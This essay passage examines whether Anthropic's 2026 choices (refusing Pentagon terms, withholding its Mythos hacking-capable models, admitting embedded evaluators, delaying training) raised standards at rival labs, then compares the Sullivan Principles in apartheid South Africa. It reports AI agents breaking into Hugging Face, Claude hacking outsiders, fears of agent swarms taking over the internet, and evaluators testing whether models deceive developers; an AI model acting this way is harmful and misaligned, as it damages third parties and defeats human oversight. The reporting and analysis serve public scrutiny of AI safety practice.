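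The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case.

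### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI had previously stayed out of classified work because, it says, its safeguards were not ready. According to Mowshowitz, it began negotiating on Wednesday 25 February and signed that Friday. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic had just lost its contract over the first two. OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

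Critics pointed to gaps in the contract language, and on 2 March OpenAI published additional terms on surveillance. Anthropic's contract is not public, so the first column below is based on Amodei's statement and Lin's order.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, but not the two it refused | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
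| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even if it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Purchased data | An example of what the law wrongly allows | Not mentioned | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" with purchased personal data |
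| Autonomous weapons | No weapons that select and attack targets without a human | No independent direction of such weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Unchanged |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Not part of the dispute | None that already require a human's approval | Unchanged |
| Intelligence agencies | Lawful foreign intelligence work allowed | Handling of private information must comply with existing law | Defence agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |
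| Enforcement | Contract | Contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own safety software and cleared staff | Unchanged |

OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic ruled out this use of its model, while OpenAI ruled it out only where another rule already requires human control. If the department decided that a weapon needed no human control, and no law required it, OpenAI's clause would not prevent the use. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so later changes would not affect the limit. Mowshowitz reports that almost all the legal opinions he saw disagreed. He concedes that the contract might lock in the current directive on autonomous weapons, but he considers that directive a weak safeguard.

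OpenAI's better argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, and OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks this restriction makes no difference because the model would be in the cloud anyway.

The surveillance terms changed more. OpenAI's first version did not address purchased data, the example Amodei had given two days earlier, but the revision did. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army whom Mowshowitz quotes, called this an improvement on current law if the department acts in good faith. He then imagined how an "evil" government lawyer might get around it. American intelligence law defines "surveillance" narrowly, and analysing records the government has already bought may not count. A single search for everyone who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York might not be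 "tracking" or "monitoring" either, because both words imply ongoing activity.

It is odd that the department accepted this clause if Mowshowitz is right that it had just refused Anthropic much the same thing. The department may have been angry with Anthropic and willing to make a concession to another company. Or it may read the clause as narrowly as Carson's hypothetical lawyer does.

OpenAI's enforcement arrangements look stronger than Anthropic's, since OpenAI runs the model and can check how the department uses it. Mowshowitz says Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, also had monitoring software and help from Anthropic engineers. But Lin found that the monitor could not block anything and that Anthropic could not see its scores. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety software, but the contract language it has published does not include that right. A department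 entitled to use the model for "all lawful purposes" could object when the software blocks a lawful request.

### What xAI and Google accepted

xAI had agreed to terms before the break. Axios reported on 23 February that Musk's company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems, and xAI published no limits comparable to OpenAI's.

Google's Gemini was already available on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. In April The Information reported that Google had signed an agreement for classified work that allowed "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly said the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and should not be used for them, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. This wording resembles Anthropic's limits but reads more like a statement of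 intent, and the word "appropriate" leaves the same loophole that Anthropic's lawyers had objected to.

None of the three companies refused the department's main demand. OpenAI and Google adopted weaker limits under the same names, while xAI took the business without a comparable public limit. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI thought antitrust law prevented it from comparing terms with Anthropic. The department could therefore negotiate with each company separately, and each had to consider that another might accept whatever it refused.

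### Support from employees and customers

Employees of the rival labs went further than their employers. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to refuse the same two uses. Employees of both companies, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In the California case, 38 people working in AI argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating AI's dangers. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement.

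This is some evidence for Amodei's view that researchers can carry one lab's standard to another. OpenAI needed those researchers, and it amended its contract within days. But despite their pressure, OpenAI kept the contract and Google later signed one.

Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's American downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, roughly doubling in two days. It also estimated that the number of people removing ChatGPT from their phones almost quadrupled on 28 February. Adler had argued that customers reward only the safety they notice, and the public fight with the president drew their attention to two contract clauses.

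The business losses are harder to estimate. Anthropic told the California court that if all the government's measures stood, it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026 revenue overall. More than a hundred business customers asked about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. However, Anthropic made its estimate while seeking the court's protection, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage. The extra downloads can't be compared directly with these losses, because many people who download Claude never pay for it.

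### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's central argument is that a supplier should not set military policy. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Amodei, unlike a president, is not accountable to voters. The argument was stronger because Claude was then the only large language model working on the classified networks, so the department could not quickly switch to another.

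PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, and that officials feared it might refuse a lawful task when commanders needed it. Michael told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. If so, he had reason to object, since commanders might have to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. Amodei says that Anthropic never objected to a particular military operation.

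These are good reasons for the department to buy from another provider, but much weaker reasons to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude for unrelated work. Amodei accepted that the department could switch and offered to help it do so.

People who admire the refusal argue that it set a public standard. OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, published part of a military contract and soon tightened the contract's terms. Without the dispute, OpenAI would have had less reason to do any of this, and the public might not have learned that contracts for "all lawful" uses could cover the analysis of purchased data.

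Others argue that the refusal only moved the work to a more willing supplier. Hegseth had said, correctly, that he had other vendors, and the refusal brought OpenAI into classified work it had previously left to Anthropic. The refusal also did not immediately end any use, including those Anthropic refused to allow, because a replacement could accept the broader terms.

The sceptics have the better case on what the military can now do, and the admirers on what companies feel obliged to say. The punishment may also have discouraged rivals from copying Anthropic's refusal, because they saw the government try to cut the company off from much of its business. The September ruling suggests that at least some of that punishment was legal. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling puts other American companies at risk if they refuse Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic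 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

### The four questions

Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million and risked far more, after Hegseth had warned it of the consequences. This was a larger sacrifice than any it had announced under the RSP, and Amodei later cited it as proof that the company would accept losses to keep to its principles. The surge in downloads offset some of the losses, but Anthropic could not have counted on it.

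The revised surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract is the best evidence in this dispute that a rival raised its standard, though the clause may prove weak in practice. No competitor turned down the work or obtained a published limit on weapons as firm as Anthropic's.

OpenAI's haste explains part of the revision. Altman admitted that the company had moved too fast, and it might have corrected some of the wording anyway. Its employees and customers also pushed for changes, though many of them were reacting to Anthropic's refusal.

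Anthropic had already loosened its own standard before the public fight, when it agreed to drop most of its restrictions. It then kept the last two under severe pressure, in the same week that it dropped the pause pledge. The two decisions are easier to reconcile in commercial terms. Anthropic could lose a good deal of business by refusing the Pentagon, but it could still train better models. It would have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused for long.

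## Anthropic's attempts in 2026 to slow the field

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it still slowed some of its own work that year. It kept its strongest models from the general public for about four months. In September it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and in November it announced that it had delayed training its next model. Amodei accompanied the last two steps with essays asking governments to require something similar of every frontier lab.

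### Holding back Mythos

By February 2026 Anthropic had the first of its Mythos-class models, which were so capable at hacking that the company offered them only to selected partners, to use in defending computer systems. It made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In a public reply to a critic in October, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He said many companies had used the time to secure their systems.

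Amodei gave no sales figures, so we have only his word for how much Anthropic sacrificed. But a company that has a better model than its rivals and sells it to only a few customers almost certainly loses revenue. Sceptics answer that calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer, includes Mythos in a series of warnings going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and finds that every warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a fundraising event. The developer admits having no proof that anyone planned the timing, but also notes that an unauthorised group got into Mythos, despite the restriction, on the day Anthropic announced it.

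A lab can withhold a model from customers and still build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk made a similar distinction in September. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to deploy what they developed.

OpenAI and Google later restricted releases of their own. In September OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access at first. OpenAI had its own reasons, although both moves look like imitation. It had concluded that Astra crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Google's reasons are less clear, but its framework has covered cyberattacks since 2024, so its own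 tests could have led it to the same decision.

It would be easier to believe that the two companies imitated Anthropic if either had held back a model that its own rules allowed it to release. Anthropic probably influenced how they restricted their models more than whether they restricted them. It had shown that a lab could keep its best model from most customers for months and remain a leading competitor.

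### The promise of embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a large group of AI agents could behave. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

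In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every frontier lab admit embedded evaluators, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

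Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which does not slow anything directly but is meant to let outsiders check any later promise to slow down. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

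Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's proposal, but that only Altman matched the commitment. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

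Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". Anthropic said the sources' account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

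A week later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The largest team whose size is public comes from Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers.

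| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Material needed to test four agreed claims about whether models work against their developers |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal chat; conversations mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
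| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

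The other three projects at OpenAI are also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), although it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four projects but observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had proposed this check as the evaluators' main job.

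OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees who later said the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak has a grievance against the company, but the published terms support him. OpenAI says no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

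Anthropic has come closer to its promise, at least with METR, but its agreements with other evaluators are more limited. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Both companies also choose who evaluates them, so evaluators who depend on them for access have a reason to be tactful even when the company has no veto. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack together, said that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report.

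### What the White House accord added

Between Altman's pledge and these agreements, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The document is only 308 words long. Its signatories agreed that each company should monitor its models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an independent external auditor and have a board committee oversee the process.

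| | What labs had offered or proposed by late September | The accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Anthropic and OpenAI: evaluators with employee-like access | An external auditor, with no rules on access |
| Publication | Anthropic and OpenAI: evaluators control their findings | No rules on publication |
| Pace of development | Anthropic: industry-wide limits | No limits |
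| Enforcement | Anthropic: governments should require evaluators | Voluntary, with no deadlines or penalties |

AI Central, a newsletter, argues that the accord's terms are weaker than what any signatory had publicly demanded. That is true of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the newsletter gives no example of a stronger demand from Meta or Nvidia. An agreement among six companies will tend to settle near what the most reluctant one accepts, but it can still be worthwhile if it raises that company's standard. AI Central doubts that the accord did so, because every frontier lab already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight.

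The accord also gave OpenAI an easier standard to cite. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four evaluators as part of its commitments under the accord. The announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. The programme probably satisfies the accord, but it falls well short of the employee-like access Altman pledged. OpenAI was worried about its trade secrets and might have weakened the pledge even without the accord, but then the only standard it could have cited would have been Altman's stronger promise.

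The signatories left open the possibility of turning these measures into law. AI Central expects such a law to suit the companies that wrote the terms and to burden smaller competitors, which would have to build the same internal systems from scratch. A bigger problem for anyone who wants the race to slow down is that a law based on the accord would not limit how fast any company develops AI.

### The training delay

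On 30 November, eleven days after its stock market debut, Anthropic said it would start training its next model in January instead of November. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei said the company would use the time to protect its models against theft and improve their alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI quotes him as saying that no particular security incident prompted the decision. He called the six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

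Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while it kept testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Smaller research projects continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Unlike the restriction on Mythos's release, the waiting period applies to the lab's own use of a model. It gives researchers time to find faults in a model before using it to build the next one.

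Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60–90 days at first. His own company's wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. A lab that fears losing its position has reason to do less alone than it would accept under a common rule. But Anthropic attached fewer conditions to this delay than to its earlier offers. According to Tech Trenches, the company offered in June to slow down only if every rival did the same, whereas the November delay does not depend on rivals.

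Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened. Anthropic set the original date, announced the new one and will decide when its safety work is good enough. It had already told investors in its prospectus on 26 October that it had delayed training a new base model by more than a month. Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the dates. METR's embedded staff might be able to check the start of training and the 14-day wait. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone will check.

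Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. The rise is not evidence of much more than that. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI, an index compiler, was adding it to its global indexes. Investors had also had a month to read about a delay. The delay hardly affected the products that bring in money now, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If the delay costs the company anything, the loss will come in 2027, when rivals may have a newer model to sell.

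OpenAI published a statement on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. But they set no threshold or timetable and named nobody to enforce the promise. OpenAI had already slowed some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, so that slowdown was not a response to Anthropic's delay. Google's clearest response was still Hassabis's endorsement of the September essay. By early December, neither company was known to have postponed a training run in response to Anthropic's delay.

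### How fast Anthropic was moving

Three weeks before Anthropic announced the delay, METR published an estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees from mid-August to late October. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought the main reason was AI's help with the research. It found no convincing sign that a shortage of computing power or data would slow progress within a year.

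METR warned that the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon. METR had begun its work before Amodei called for a slowdown, so the estimate does not show that Anthropic sped up after telling others to slow down.

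If Anthropic had stopped all progress for six weeks and improved its models at twice the previous year's rate for the rest of the year, it would still have advanced about 1.8 times as far as in the year before. At the lowest rate in METR's range, it would have advanced about 1.15 times as far. The actual six-week delay affects only one training run, so it slows the company less than a complete halt would.

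METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is a serious criticism because such reports were Anthropic's main replacement for its pause pledge. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR's scrutiny. But it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the public version of METR's report, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment.

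Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder who oversees the RSP, defended the redactions. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other labs a "roadmap" for going faster. His second reason is a good one in a race, because rivals can copy a research method as easily as a safeguard. It also means the public cannot check how fast a lab is moving without some risk of helping its competitors speed up.

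### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, listed nine examples in October to argue that Anthropic's conduct did not match its calls for caution. Mowshowitz reproduces the examples and summarises Amodei's answers.

| Calvin's examples | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before the call to slow down |
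| RSP version 3.0, without the pause pledge; a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of models | Changes that gave the company necessary flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill that would override some state laws | Matters the company could have handled better |

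The first answer is weak for two of the four examples. A chip team and computing contracts are normal for a company of Anthropic's size, but using AI to speed up AI research is the danger Amodei gave as his first reason for slowing down.

The draft bill is the most troubling of Calvin's examples, because Anthropic was privately asking Congress for less than Amodei asked for in public. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had called for giving the government power to block the release of dangerous models. Under the draft, which leaked in mid-October, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting, which critics said included parts of SB 53. After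 the leak, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the language on state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

Amodei answered Calvin with his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety in the previous year at a cost to its business, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's examples. The list shows that Anthropic makes sacrifices, but Amodei's theory also requires rivals to follow, and the list is much less encouraging about whether they do.

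| Amodei's examples | What rivals did |
|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Large developers must now comply with SB 53 |
| Strict filters for biological weapons | Several added filters, but some advertise that theirs are more permissive |
| Holding back Mythos | OpenAI and Google later restricted models, probably because of their own findings |
| Asking for government power to block releases | OpenAI was calling for binding federal oversight by September |
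| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | None turned down the work |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | OpenAI stopped supporting them |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | None had followed, as far as Amodei knew |
| Publishing detailed reports on risk | OpenAI and sometimes Google publish them too |

The filters are an especially awkward example for Amodei. He says they block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors "sometimes sell against us by touting their more permissive bio capabilities". If so, Anthropic's stricter filters gave its competitors a selling point. Other labs had adopted such filters earlier, but this suggests that they matched Anthropic's strictness only to the point where customers began to object.

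Amodei also listed a recent contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, but he doesn't think any of these decisions was a scheme. He also thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

### Whether safety requires first place

Anthropic made the comment about second place after the White House accord. Taken literally, the comment would justify almost any acceleration, because a company that can do nothing for safety from behind must get ahead first. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei made the more moderate claim that a race to the top is "hugely more effective" if the company leading it is at the frontier. This claim does not require first place, because several companies can be at the frontier at once.

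In his second essay, he moves further from the original comment, accepting that the race to the top works to some extent even when Anthropic isn't in the lead, and that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes from this that if Anthropic can raise standards from second or joint first place, it has less reason to race for superintelligence while doing so, especially if the standard it is promoting is still far too low.

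Anthropic's history supports the weaker claim. When it published the RSP in 2023, OpenAI had the best-known chatbot and at least as capable a model, and OpenAI adopted a similar framework within three months. Holding back Mythos did require a lead, because only a company that is ahead can delay the arrival of a new capability. If a rival had already been selling an equally good model, the restriction would have given defenders little extra time. A lab in second place can still publish a framework, share a safeguard or give evaluators access. Amodei has not estimated how much influence Anthropic would lose by staying slightly behind, or how much it accelerates the field by staying ahead.

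### The four questions

Anthropic probably gave up the most by holding back Mythos, because it was a finished product that customers wanted. The company also gave up some secrecy to the evaluators. METR's November report has already embarrassed it, though that report came from an earlier, separate arrangement and the evaluators are not yet fully in place. How much Anthropic loses by delaying training will depend on what competitors release in 2027.

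OpenAI's evaluator programme is the clearest change in a rival. Altman made his promise on the day Amodei published the essay and used almost the same words, so coincidence is very unlikely. Two months later, OpenAI delivered a set of short projects with selected staff and agreed topics. This gave outsiders more access than before, but much less than Altman had promised.

OpenAI had strong reasons to admit outsiders even without Anthropic's example. Its agents had attacked another company, the White House had asked for independent audits, and California sued it over loss of control of its models in the week OpenAI announced the programme. Anthropic's example best explains why Altman promised employee-like access in September, but OpenAI didn't keep that part of its promise.

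Anthropic's own standard rose in some respects after February. It accepted a delay that did not depend on its competitors, and it let METR examine work that it had previously described only in its own reports. But it also drafted a bill weaker than the laws Amodei was calling for, and its August risk report understated how quickly its models were improving. Outsiders learned about the bill from a leak and about the understatement from METR.

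## American companies in apartheid South Africa

In the 1970s and 1980s, American companies in South Africa also argued that they could do more good by staying than by leaving. Apartheid, the system of racial laws that a white government introduced in 1948, denied Black people political rights and controlled where they could live and work. Opponents of apartheid wanted foreign companies to leave. Many American companies instead signed a code of conduct, the Sullivan Principles, and said they would improve the country from inside. Ten years after introducing the code, its author called on the companies to leave South Africa.

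South African law classified people as white, African, coloured (of mixed ancestry) or Asian. "Black" here covers the last three groups.

### A critic on General Motors' board

Leon Sullivan was a Baptist minister in Philadelphia. From 1958 he helped organise 400 Black ministers who urged their congregations not to buy from firms that refused to hire Black people for professional and managerial jobs, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*. In 1971 he joined the board of General Motors (GM), becoming the first Black director of a major American corporation.

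At Sullivan's first meeting, an Episcopal bishop proposed that GM leave South Africa. Sullivan spoke in favour, against the rest of the board, but the proposal won only 1.29% of the votes. *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman 2003) says the other directors snubbed him for months afterwards. The Harvard Crimson reports that by 1975 he had failed to persuade any company to withdraw. When he visited South Africa that year, American managers and a few moderate Black leaders suggested that he ask companies for better working conditions instead, and he took their advice.

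In March 1977, twelve companies, including GM, Ford, IBM and Mobil, endorsed six principles. They promised to:

1. desegregate eating, toilet and work facilities
2. treat all employees fairly
3. give equal pay for equal or comparable work
4. train Black workers for skilled and supervisory jobs
5. promote more of them to management
6. improve employees' housing, schooling, transport and health care.

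The code did not ask companies to break South African law, which reserved many skilled jobs for whites. It also left out trade unions, apparently because several important companies refused to accept them. Companies were nervous about even these modest promises. A month later, Union Carbide wrote to Sullivan that it had taken down nearly all its whites-only toilet signs, and that the best way to keep them down was "to be quiet about it".

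### Why so many companies signed

In June 1976, South African police fired on protesting students in Soweto, a Black township outside Johannesburg, and set off a national uprising. American students then occupied university buildings to demand that their universities sell their shares in companies with South African operations. Harvard and some other universities decided to keep shares in companies that were promoting reform. They needed a way to identify those companies, and Sullivan's code was the only one available.

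| Date | Signatories | American companies in South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| March 1977 | 12 | About 350 |
| October 1981 | 144 | About 350 |
| November 1984 | 128 | About 350 |
| June 1987 | More than 100 | Nearly 200 |

Investors therefore did more to spread the code than the example of the first twelve companies did. Seidman argues that without pressure from the anti-apartheid movement, no company would have shown any interest in it. This pressure is also why the grades became public. The companies had planned to publish only a combined report on everyone's progress, but universities and pension funds needed to know how each company was doing.

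### How companies earned their grades

Sullivan hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to grade the signatories each year, and they paid for the grading. By 1984 they had to complete a 55-page questionnaire. The firm rated signatories as making good progress, making progress or needing to become more active. In October 1981, 58% of the subsidiaries that responded were in the top two groups and 42% were in the lowest.

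Most of the answers came from local managers, and nobody outside the company checked them. The main exception was spending on local communities, which auditors verified. Arthur D. Little did not ask employees or unions what they thought. Many companies linked their South African managers' bonuses to the grade, and the managers soon learned that the surest way to improve it was to spend money on Black schools, housing and clinics. Sal Marzullo of Mobil, who chaired the signatories' support group, wanted the graders to give credit for providing qualified teachers as well as for building classrooms.

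Estimates of this spending conflict. *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (Huber 1984), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that the signatories had spent more than $78 million since 1977, including $22.4 million in 1983. Seidman gives a little over $15 million for 1977 to mid-1985. Her total for eight years is lower than the signatories' own figure for 1983, so she may have counted only some of the spending, or one of the figures is wrong. If the signatories' figure is right, they spent about $340 per employee in 1983.

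The grades were a poor guide to how companies treated unions. Colgate-Palmolive had the highest rating when it refused even to meet the Chemical Workers' Industrial Union in 1980. Thirty-one companies were in the top group in 1982, but in the three years after the government began to reform its labour laws, only nine American companies signed formal agreements with unions representing Black workers. These figures come from *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), a history of the code in South African workplaces that draws on interviews with former workers and union organisers.

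### What workers gained

By 1981, 95% of the signatories that responded said they had desegregated their facilities. *One Step--In the Wrong Direction* (Schmidt, 1982) pointed out that this changed little because Black and white employees did different jobs. A company could open a locker room to all races in a work area where everyone was white. The signatories' managers were 97% white and 1.5% African. The companies employed 39,183 Africans and were training 34 of them as managers.

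Equal pay for equal work had the same weakness. Black workers' wages rose seven percentage points more than white workers' in the year to June 1981, but from such a low base that the gap in rand could still grow. Suppose a white worker earned 430 rand a month and an African worker 100, roughly the national ratio in manufacturing. If the white worker got a 10% rise and the African worker 17%, the gap would grow from 330 rand to 356.

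Seidman reports that Black employees' share of supervisory jobs at the signatories rose from 3% in 1977 to 16% in 1993. Black people made up about 84% of the population, and at that pace their share of supervisory jobs would have taken over 80 more years to match. A long recession was partly to blame for the slow progress, because it left companies with few new jobs to fill.

Workers got more out of the code when they used it themselves. In the Colgate dispute, the union wrote to Sullivan that the company was breaking his principles. A shop steward also cited the principles when he encouraged Black workers to use the white changing room, though they had to leave it again. The union then organised a national boycott of Colgate's products and voted to strike, and in August 1981 the company recognised it. The boycott and the threat of a strike probably did more than the code to win recognition,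 but the union could use the code to hold Colgate to a public promise. Other organisers remember targeting American and European companies because they could put pressure on head offices abroad.

The signatories employed only 0.7% of South Africa's Black workforce in 1981, so the code would have directly helped few Black workers even if the companies had kept every promise. Supporters therefore hoped that it would also influence the government and other employers.

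### The law and other employers

In July 1977, four months after Sullivan published the code, the government appointed the Wiehahn Commission to review labour law. The commission recommended that African workers be allowed to join registered unions and that the government stop reserving jobs by race and requiring segregation at work. The government adopted much of this between 1979 and 1981. A committee of signatories reported that the code had helped bring about the commission's work. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* finds some evidence for this, but the government would have had strong reasons to reform labour law without Sullivan. Employers were short of skilled workers, and the government wanted to control the growing Black unions and calm opinion abroad.

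Changes outside the workplace came later. In 1986, during another national uprising, the government repealed the pass laws, which restricted Africans' movement. Africans still could not vote for the national parliament in 1987.

It is even harder to show that the signatories changed other companies. Arthur D. Little never tested their frequent claim to be an example to South African business. Pat Horn, who ran literacy classes for factory workers, recalled that workers at American companies generally fared better than those at South African ones. Emma Mashinini, a union leader, saw little difference. If Horn is right, local competitors had not caught up with the American companies' higher standard.

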